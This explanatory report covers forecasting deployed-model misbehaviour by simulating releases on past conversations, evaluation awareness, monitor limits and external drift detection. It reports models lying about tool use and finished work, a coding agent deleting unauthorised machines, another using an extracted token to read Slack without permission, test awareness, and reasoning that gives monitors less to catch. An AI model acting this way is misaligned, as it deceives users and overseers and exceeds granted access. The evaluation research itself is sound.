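Suppose a user has asked GPT-5.2 to compare two phone contracts and then asks what the cheaper one would cost over three years. The researchers keep the conversation through that question, delete GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 answer instead. If GPT-5.4 uses its browser tool to do the multiplication but behaves as though it had searched the web, the grader records a case of "calculator hacking".

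Williams and colleagues use the notation 5.4 → 5.2 for replies by GPT-5.4 in conversations that users had with GPT-5.2. They simulate only one reply, so the simulation doesn't include the user's reaction. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### The test on GPT-5 models

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason before they answer. The researchers forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour without knowing the outcome, and reconstructed forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact.

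The study tracked 20 categories of model behaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate, extremism and help with violent crime. The other nine include inventing facts, lying about tools, claiming to have finished incomplete work, and stating in the reasoning that a conversation is a test. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply of each conversation.

The researchers compared the forecasts with two baselines. The first used OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. To turn its scores into predicted rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the logarithms of the test scores and real rates of three earlier models. The second baseline assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2.

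Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses: the simulation would beat the unchanged rates (H1), it would beat the difficult prompts (H2), and no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear above the detection threshold of about 0.003%.

### Predicting the direction of change

To predict whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common, the researchers compared simulated rates for the new and old models. They focused on categories whose real rate then changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the 13 such cases where both methods gave a prediction, the simulation was right 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts were right seven times (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those the difficult prompts do not cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

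The Decoder reported, without mentioning these restrictions, that the simulation predicted trends correctly 92% of the time. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the other nine come from the retrospective studies. Extremism accounts for three of the difficult prompts' six misses. No model gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts on extremism, so those prompts could not show a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten cases, and the difficult prompts in seven.

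For the 14 smaller changes in the same nine categories, the simulation was right about eight and the difficult prompts were right about nine, which is little better than guessing. A wrong prediction matters less when the rate barely changes, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change by a factor of 1.5. A developer therefore cannot assume that a predicted rise has a 92% chance of being real.

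### Predicting the rate

To measure how close a forecast f came to the real rate r, Williams and colleagues divide the larger by the smaller:

error = max(f/r, r/f).

For hate, the simulation predicted 25.1 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 39.0. The forecast was too low by a factor of 39.0/25.1 = 1.55, which counts as the same size of error as a forecast of 60.6, too high by that factor. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rate of 17.9 would continue gives a larger error of 39.0/17.9 = 2.18.

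The next table compares eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4. Rates are cases per 100,000 replies, and the errors are calculated from the rounded rates.

| Category | Real rate | Simulation | GPT-5.2's rate | Error of simulation | Error of GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
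| Needless requests for confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 21 | 3.2 |

OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5-fold over all the forecasts, with the worst errors about ten times larger. Predicted and real rates also correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts). The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism, so any method that ranked the categories correctly would score well.

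For the formal tests, the researchers used a score that measures how surprising the observed result would be if the forecast were true. If a misbehaviour appears in a share q of the replies and the forecast was p, the score is

−[q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)],

and lower is better. On this score the simulation beat the unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. Two failures account for most of that. Fabricated facts cost the simulation 10.0 points relative to the unchanged rates and calculator hacking 5.7, in units of 0.0001, while lying about tools gained it 9.7. The total over all 20 categories was 6.5 points in favour of the unchanged rates. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have been almost level.

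The simulation did worse overall than assuming that GPT-5.4's rates would match GPT-5.2's, but it may still be useful because an assumption of no change can never warn of a rise. The simulation was closer to the real rate in eight of the 11 categories where the two models' real rates differed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine where rates were more stable.

### How much of this was a prediction

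Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April, so they made the new forecasts without knowing the outcome.

After seeing the outcome, the team found two mistakes in the inputs. They had miscalculated the rates implied by the difficult prompts, and they had copied GPT-5.2's real rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better than its rivals.

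They calculated how often chance would produce an average difference in score at least as favourable as the one observed. If two methods are equally good, the difference in each category could as easily have had the opposite sign. Nine categories allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs. In the final comparison with the difficult prompts, 24 of these gave an average at least as favourable as the actual result, so p = 24/512 = 0.047.

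| Forecasts | p, against unchanged rates | p, against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but blind | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with the two mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before the release did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The evidence that simulation beats OpenAI's older test is therefore encouraging but limited, and there is no evidence that it beats the unchanged rates on average.

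### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, for example in its tools or serving software, or because users bring different conversations to the new model than they brought to the old one. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these effects by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The prompts then match real use exactly, so any remaining difference between simulated and real behaviour comes from the environment or from chance.

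Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 40 of 100,000 real replies. The 5.4 → 5.4 simulation produces 20, and the original 5.4 → 5.2 forecast was 30.

- Environment error: 40/20 = 2.
- Prompt error: 30/20 = 1.5.
- Error of the forecast: 40/30 = 1.33.

The environment halved the rate and the older prompts raised it by 50%, so the two errors partly cancelled out. A forecast can therefore be accurate even when the simulation is poor, which is a reason to ask a developer for all three figures.

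For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real service, and say they have since fixed this. Tool misuse is likely to be especially sensitive to such differences.

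Prompts also change while a model is in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may account for some of that variation. The researchers had sampled GPT-5.2's conversations over about seven weeks to cover a broad range of use, and they now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

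### The search for new faults

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is the only significant new misalignment in ChatGPT that Williams and colleagues know of from the period. Their automated audit found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1's release. The old conversations did not need to contain examples of the behaviour, because the new model produced them in its own replies.

The researchers call this limited evidence because it concerns one relatively common fault that they already knew about when they ran the audit. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new, as they had predicted. That result depends on their assumption that the audit spots any behaviour that occurs at least ten times, but the AuditBench investigator sometimes misread the evidence it had. They could test this assumption by planting ten examples of an invented fault among 700,000 replies and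 checking whether the audit reports it.

### Whether the model recognized the simulation

Evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, as OpenAI notes in an earlier research post.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. They gave finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

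| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | within 2.6-fold of real traffic | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | within 2.6-fold of real traffic | 0.84–76.0% |

The conventional tests included mathematics and programming problems and tests for scheming and cheating, and the separate copy recognized all these types as tests. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. A commenter on a forum post by Williams and colleagues adds that tool errors and other surprises also make a model suspect it is being tested, both in real use and in simulation.

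These results are among the clearest in the study because they differ so much from those of conventional tests. They hold for GPT-5.2 in chat, but later figures for a newer model working as a coding agent are less reassuring.

### Simulating tools for agents

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over the network. To replay such a task exactly, researchers would need every file and outside service as it was at the time. Connecting an untested model to the live systems instead would be unsafe.

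Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. For each command the agent issued, this simulator wrote the response that the real tool would probably have given. It had four aids:

- the original record of the task, so that an identical command could get an identical response;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands safely;
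- a database of past commands and responses from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5, then unreleased, redid the final turn. A judging model then compared the real and simulated versions side by side and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

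A result near 50% can mean that the simulation is excellent or that the judge is poor. This judge had some ability, since it easily spotted simulations made without aids. Replaying the tasks with GPT-5.4 itself also produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. But the original record helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one, as it might when it misbehaves in a new way, because the simulator then has to invent more of the responses.

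### Later releases

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses a simulation to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, would behave in ChatGPT. The simulation predicted about as much disallowed content overall as with GPT-5.5, with disallowed sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and harmful replies about mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only statistically significant changes, by a lenient test that could wrongly flag up to one in ten unchanged categories. OpenAI judged that the rate of sexual content would still be low and within its safety bar, but gave no figure for that bar.

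The simulation had improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. The Sol simulation contained no calculator hacking, but an earlier version of the method had found only a twentieth of the real amount, so this result needs to be checked against real use.

That confirmation is the fifth step, and OpenAI could not complete it for GPT-5.5. It had changed the simulation too much since publishing those forecasts to compare them fairly with the real rates. It promised to prioritise such comparisons in future. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the old graders and software until the check is done, even if it has a better version for the next forecast.

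The forecasts for coding agents have been roughly checked against real use. Simulated Codex tasks suggested that Sol would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others, killed the processes running on them and deleted working files.

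OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September, with Sol on 54,218 past Codex tasks. The monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%), a difference too large to be explained by chance. But it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one simulated task, Astra was asked to find the cause of duplicate notifications. It extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

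Differences in test awareness reported in the system card make the comparison harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but this check misses any awareness that a model did not write down.

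The other difficulty is that the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' did. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. This probably affects deception more than destructive actions, because OpenAI found that a monitor can often recognize destructive actions without seeing the reasoning.

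### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Researchers outside OpenAI do not have ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. WildChat contains about one million of them, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to the publication of their chats.

Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations and regenerated the last reply with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider can therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of which faults are common, but it is a weak basis for saying that one version is worse than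 the last.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the experiment to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. About 95% of its forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. When given WildChat prompts, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, so an outside audit with these prompts might have found the fault.

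Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised Williams and colleagues' average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a rise from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The effect depends on the fault, and for concealed uncertainty the error roughly tripled, because the final answer alone does not show that the model was uncertain.

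WildChat's greatest weakness is its age. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, 3% contain only a greeting, and few resemble the long tasks that people now give to agents. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors in six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. They put the difference at about 37-fold, but this figure cannot be on the same scale as their 3.6-fold average, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

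A sample of 100,000 is also small for estimating how often rare faults occur. GPT-5.4 produced extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 real replies. Even if WildChat matched real use perfectly, an auditor could expect only about five cases in the sample, and might easily find two or eight by chance.

Public prompts let anyone compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models had published scores from Anthropic's Petri, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising, since Petri tests for severe misbehaviour in invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's average scores may largely reflect ordinary failings, such as overconfidence and poorly judged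 refusals. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

OpenAI generated the WildChat replies with the same safety software that it uses in its product. An outside researcher who sends the conversations through an API may get a different system prompt and different filters, and so may not be testing the system that ChatGPT users get. The researcher also could not measure the resulting error, because the real rates of misbehaviour are private.

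### What the check can miss

The forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The ChatGPT study excluded business customers, traffic from other companies' applications, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People who plan to misuse a model have a reason to choose the settings that keep them out of the sample.

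Checking a forecast against real use does not check the grader, because the same grader produces both figures. If a fault occurs in 40 of 100,000 replies and the grader misses half, the simulation and the later measurement may both give 20. The forecast would look perfect, although the true rate is twice as high. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, but OpenAI warns that the one for fabricated facts is less precise. People would need to check the grader on each new model's replies, as with the judges in the healthcare study.

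The sample size also limits the method. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For rarer faults, Williams and colleagues propose sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for this so that the estimate still applies to ordinary use. If risky conversations were 1% of traffic but half of the sample, each case found among them would count as one fiftieth of a case. This would help only if the developer could already recognize risky conversations.

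Old conversations are a poor guide to how people will use a new ability. If a release lets the model make payments, no earlier conversation will contain a user asking it to do so. The method may also miss harm that builds up over many exchanges, because the earlier replies in every simulated conversation come from the old model. If the new model encouraged dependence a little in each reply, each simulation would contain only one of those replies. This could explain why the forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, but an unrealistic environment could also have caused the error.

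OpenAI also runs every part of the process, from choosing the conversations and writing the graders to simulating the release and measuring the outcome. Registering the forecasts publicly prevents anyone from quietly revising them, and Williams and colleagues disclosed mistakes that had made their method look better. But one of those mistakes was a wrong figure for a real rate that only OpenAI could look up, so an outsider reading the registered forecasts could not have noticed it.

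Sheahan and Carroll encourage other laboratories to test public conversations against their own private data, but do not report that any has done so. Williams and colleagues do not report a replication outside OpenAI either. Until another group repeats the work, it will be unclear how much the error rates depend on OpenAI's models, users and graders.

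## Detecting from outside that a released model has changed

OpenAI can measure misbehaviour in real use because it has users' conversations with its models. An outsider with an ordinary customer account can only send prompts to a service and compare the replies over time. This can reveal behavioural drift, a change in how a deployed system behaves, but often not its cause or whether it affects safety.

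### The ChatGPT comparison of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that worked without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was hard to call either model better or worse in general.

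Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found changed behaviour, not lost ability. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers, so "prime" was always the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

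Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the drop remained. The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite, but the March version got most of the primes and most of the composites right, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's reply. The results may differ because Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range in which about 95% of composites have one. A model that checks for small factors and otherwise guesses "prime" would do well on the random set and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

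The reply was clearly right about the programs. The June GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and once Chen and colleagues removed them, 70% of its programs passed, compared with 52% for the March version. Its coding had improved, but the update would still have broken any software that expected bare code.

The study's safety test had 100 sensitive questions. GPT-4 answered 21 of them in March and 5 in June, a drop too large to be explained by chance. GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June, a rise that could be due to chance. With a popular jailbreak added to each question, GPT-4 answered 78 in March and 31 in June.

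Chen and colleagues gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice each. Between the two runs, the March version's answers differed on 2.8% of the questions and the June version's on 7.0%, while 27% of answers changed from one version to the other. Without repeating the survey on the same version, a tester can't tell drift from ordinary randomness.

OpenAI had labelled these versions as different, but later researchers found changes behind an unchanged name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that the provider can reassign to newer versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also notes that none of the outside studies it reviews state the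 smallest change they could have detected.

### Model Equality Testing

Many companies sell access to open-weight models through an endpoint, an address to which customers' programs send prompts. A company may quantise the model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save money, or alter it in other ways without telling customers. Because the original weights are public, a tester can run the original model and compare its outputs with those from the endpoint.

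Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question: do two collections of text come from the same distribution? In their main experiment, they took 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and had each source continue each fragment ten times on average, for up to 50 tokens. This gave 250 completions from the reference weights and 250 from the model under test. Their statistic is

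D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 · E[k(p, q)],

where p and p′ are two reference completions of the same prompt, q and q′ are two from the model under test, and k counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. D is large when completions resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source.

Suppose the reference produces "a cat sat" and "a cat ran", and the service produces "the dog sat" and "the dog ran". The two sentences from each source match in two positions. A reference sentence and a service sentence match in 0.5 positions on average, so D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If the service had produced the same two sentences as the reference, the cross-source average would be 2.5 and D would be −1.

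To find out how large D can get by chance, Gao and colleagues repeatedly computed it for two samples from the reference. A tester with few reference samples can instead shuffle the completions between the two groups and recompute D each time. If fewer than 5% of these values reach the observed D, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

The test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% across several kinds of quantisation and watermarking, but the test was much weaker against the mildest quantisation. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass over 1,000 examples, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

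In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models at a significance level of 1%. Eleven (35%) differed from the weights that Meta had published. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed and all of Together AI's passed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and that no provider saw the results before publication.

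A failed test does not mean the service is worse. On a set of programming tasks, D explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in accuracy between two endpoints.

### Tests cheap enough to run every hour

Some services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens. These contain far more information than the one token the service prints. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. The values fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, partly because the service processes other customers' requests in the same batch. They therefore average repeated readings and compute

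S = (1/m) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average log-probabilities in the earlier and later readings, and m is the number of tokens. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At the lowest randomness setting, an unchanged model sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time.

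When two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model produces the same token three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, so one prompt is not enough. The researchers use five prompts with three replies each. An unchanged model gives three matching replies to every prompt with probability (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

Both papers tested their methods on open-weight models that the researchers had altered slightly. Detection is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs cover a year of hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices.

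| Experiment | Method | Output needed | Detection | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| 2025 | Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| 2025 | Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 2026 | Model Equality Testing, lowest randomness | Text | 0.88 | $67 |
| 2026 | Tied tokens | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The 2026 experiment used more models and a wider range of changes, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

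Both teams then monitored commercial services. Log-probability tracking covered 189 endpoints for up to several months each and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not answer and two declined to give details. The tied-token method found eight lasting changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. Outside the providers, the causes of most of the others are unknown.

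### Substituted models and evasive providers

A provider that cheats has a reason to evade such tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that it could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or replace the model for only some requests. A test that sends "x" every hour would be easy to recognise. A provider can also return less information or raise the cost of testing. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which makes single-token tests more expensive, whatever the reason for the rule.

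Quantisation is hard to detect from text alone. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised copy, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. In their tests, Model Equality Testing had less than 20% power on smaller models, well below the median power that Gao and colleagues reported. Asking a model for its name is even less reliable, because an instruction in the system prompt can make it claim to be another model.

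Replacing one model with a quite different one is easier to detect. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines shadow APIs, which are unofficial resellers of well-known models, and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed detectably from OpenAI's own on mathematics and science questions. *KBF* (2026) fingerprints a model by the limits of its knowledge, and it detected all 155 substitutions in its test. It raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints, but with so few controls, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

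Cai and colleagues suggest using secure processors to certify which model produced an answer. This would give much stronger evidence than comparing text, but providers would have to adopt it.

### How many prompts a safety comparison needs

A safety comparison takes far more queries than a test for any change at all. Suppose a service gives unsafe answers to 1% of a tester's prompts, and the tester wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate doubles. At the 5% significance level, the number of prompts needed for each version is

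n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.01 · 0.99 + 0.02 · 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

If the rate of unsafe answers rose from 1% to 2%, a tester who asked 2,300 different questions would expect about 23 unsafe answers before the change and 46 after it. With 100 questions, as in the ChatGPT study, the expected numbers would be one and two. Asking those 100 questions 23 times each would not solve the problem, because the results would be precise for those questions but reveal little about others. The tester must also collect the first 2,300 answers before the change, since the old version may be gone by the time anyone suspects that the model has changed.

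If the tester repeats the comparison every day at the 5% level, an unchanged model will set off about 0.05 × 365 ≈ 18 false alarms a year. If the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. They are not independent if the tester compares each day's answers with the same starting sample, because a starting sample that happened to contain unusually few unsafe answers will lead to false alarms day after day.

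The tester could keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5% by dividing the significance level by 365. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 3.81, and each comparison needs about 6,400 answers per version instead of 2,300.

Hourly tests make the problem worse. Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to monitor endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hours. At the 5% level, that many tests would produce nearly 19,000 false alarms. The researchers therefore reported a change only if S was above a fixed minimum and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. A rule this strict misses small changes.

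### Faults in the serving software

Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that three faults in the systems that run Claude intermittently degraded its responses between August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality output more often than it should have.

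As with the GPT-4o update, users noticed Claude's performance problems and complained. InfoQ reports in *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) that Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms and that the problems at first looked like normal variation. In a status notice quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that one fault had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and had grown worse from 29 August. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16%, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

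A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect from outside. Suppose a fault doubles the rate of unsafe answers from 1% to 2%, but only in 16% of requests. The overall rate then rises to 1.16%, and the tester needs about 65,000 answers each from before and after the fault, instead of the 2,300 each needed if it affected every request. A tester whose requests all happen to reach servers without the fault will never see it. The provider can find such a fault more easily because it can compare its servers with each other.

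Researchers also see unexplained changes when they keep using the same version of a model. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one component of a model's bias halved between June and August while a related component stayed the same. A single overall score could have hidden this. The paper recommends recording the date of every test as well as the model's name, because customers cannot control the serving software.

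### Changes made by customers

Customers can fine-tune an open-weight model themselves, and some companies offer fine-tuning of their private models as a service. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reviews earlier evidence that fine-tuning can undo safety training. In one study from 2023, a hundred harmful examples or fewer were enough to get past a model's safeguards. In another, from 2025, training on a narrow programming task produced misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. A customer can therefore weaken a model's safety training without meaning to. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that training on code changes how a model continues Wikipedia articles.

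An outsider can learn nothing about these private versions by testing the developer's own endpoint. They would have to test each customer's product separately, often without knowing which model it uses.

CANARY is a method for someone who has the weights of both the original and the fine-tuned model, such as a company checking a model from a supplier. It works as follows:

1. Run both models on the same 10 to 30 ordinary prompts and record their activations at a middle layer.
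2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Pass the difference through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, and remove the features that reflect only style and formatting.
4. Add up the squares of what remains, and compare this score with that of a fine-tuned model known to be harmless.

Parekh fine-tuned small models on medical advice, some of it harmful. In the main experiment, which used a model with half a billion weights, the score separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens did not raise the score. A method that searched the model's written answers found nothing until 7.5% of the examples were harmful.

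That comparison overstates CANARY's advantage, because the search of written answers used only 30 prompts. By the rule for clean samples, finding no harmful answers among 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

The paper's summary claims near-perfect detection at 1% in four model families, but the detailed results for three of the four models are for 5% or more. One of these three reached only 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The largest model had two billion weights, so the method is untested on models as large as current products.

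Detection also fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when Parekh used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Log-probability tracking has the same weakness. In one comparison, 16 steps of LoRA moved a model's weights less than a thousandth as far as 16 steps of full fine-tuning. Parekh argues that LoRA also limits how much harm an attacker can plant, but does not measure this. A small change in the weights can still matter. In the healthcare study, light training made Meditron refuse most harmless prompts.

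### "Is it the same model?" and "Is it still safe?"

An identity test checks for any change in a service's output, while a safety test measures how often the output is harmful, so the two can give different results.

| Event | Identity test | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| The provider moves an unchanged model to new processors | May raise an alarm | Pass |
| An update improves coding and leaves refusals alone | Alarm | Pass |
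| An update weakens refusals | Alarm | Fail, if the sample is large enough |
| Users share a new jailbreak for an unchanged model | Pass | Fail, if the tester includes the jailbreak |
| A fault affects 1% of requests | Probably pass | Probably pass |

A statistic in *RADE* (2026) partly connects the two questions. It is the share of requests for which the type of outcome differs between two versions,

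D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

where g is the outcome for request x, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a human. Suppose 60 of 2,000 prompts change outcome after an update, so D is 3%. If 45 of them went from refusal to answer and 15 the other way, someone has to read those 60 replies to judge whether the change was for the better. The statistic misses an answer that stays an answer but becomes more dangerous, so *RADE* recommends scoring the content as well.

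Chauvin and colleagues propose using their cheap test as a first alert to trigger a more thorough investigation. An outside monitor could run an identity test every hour and a full safety comparison after each alarm. The monitor would still need to run safety tests on a regular schedule and add newly discovered jailbreaks to them, because an unchanged model can become easier to misuse as attackers learn new techniques.

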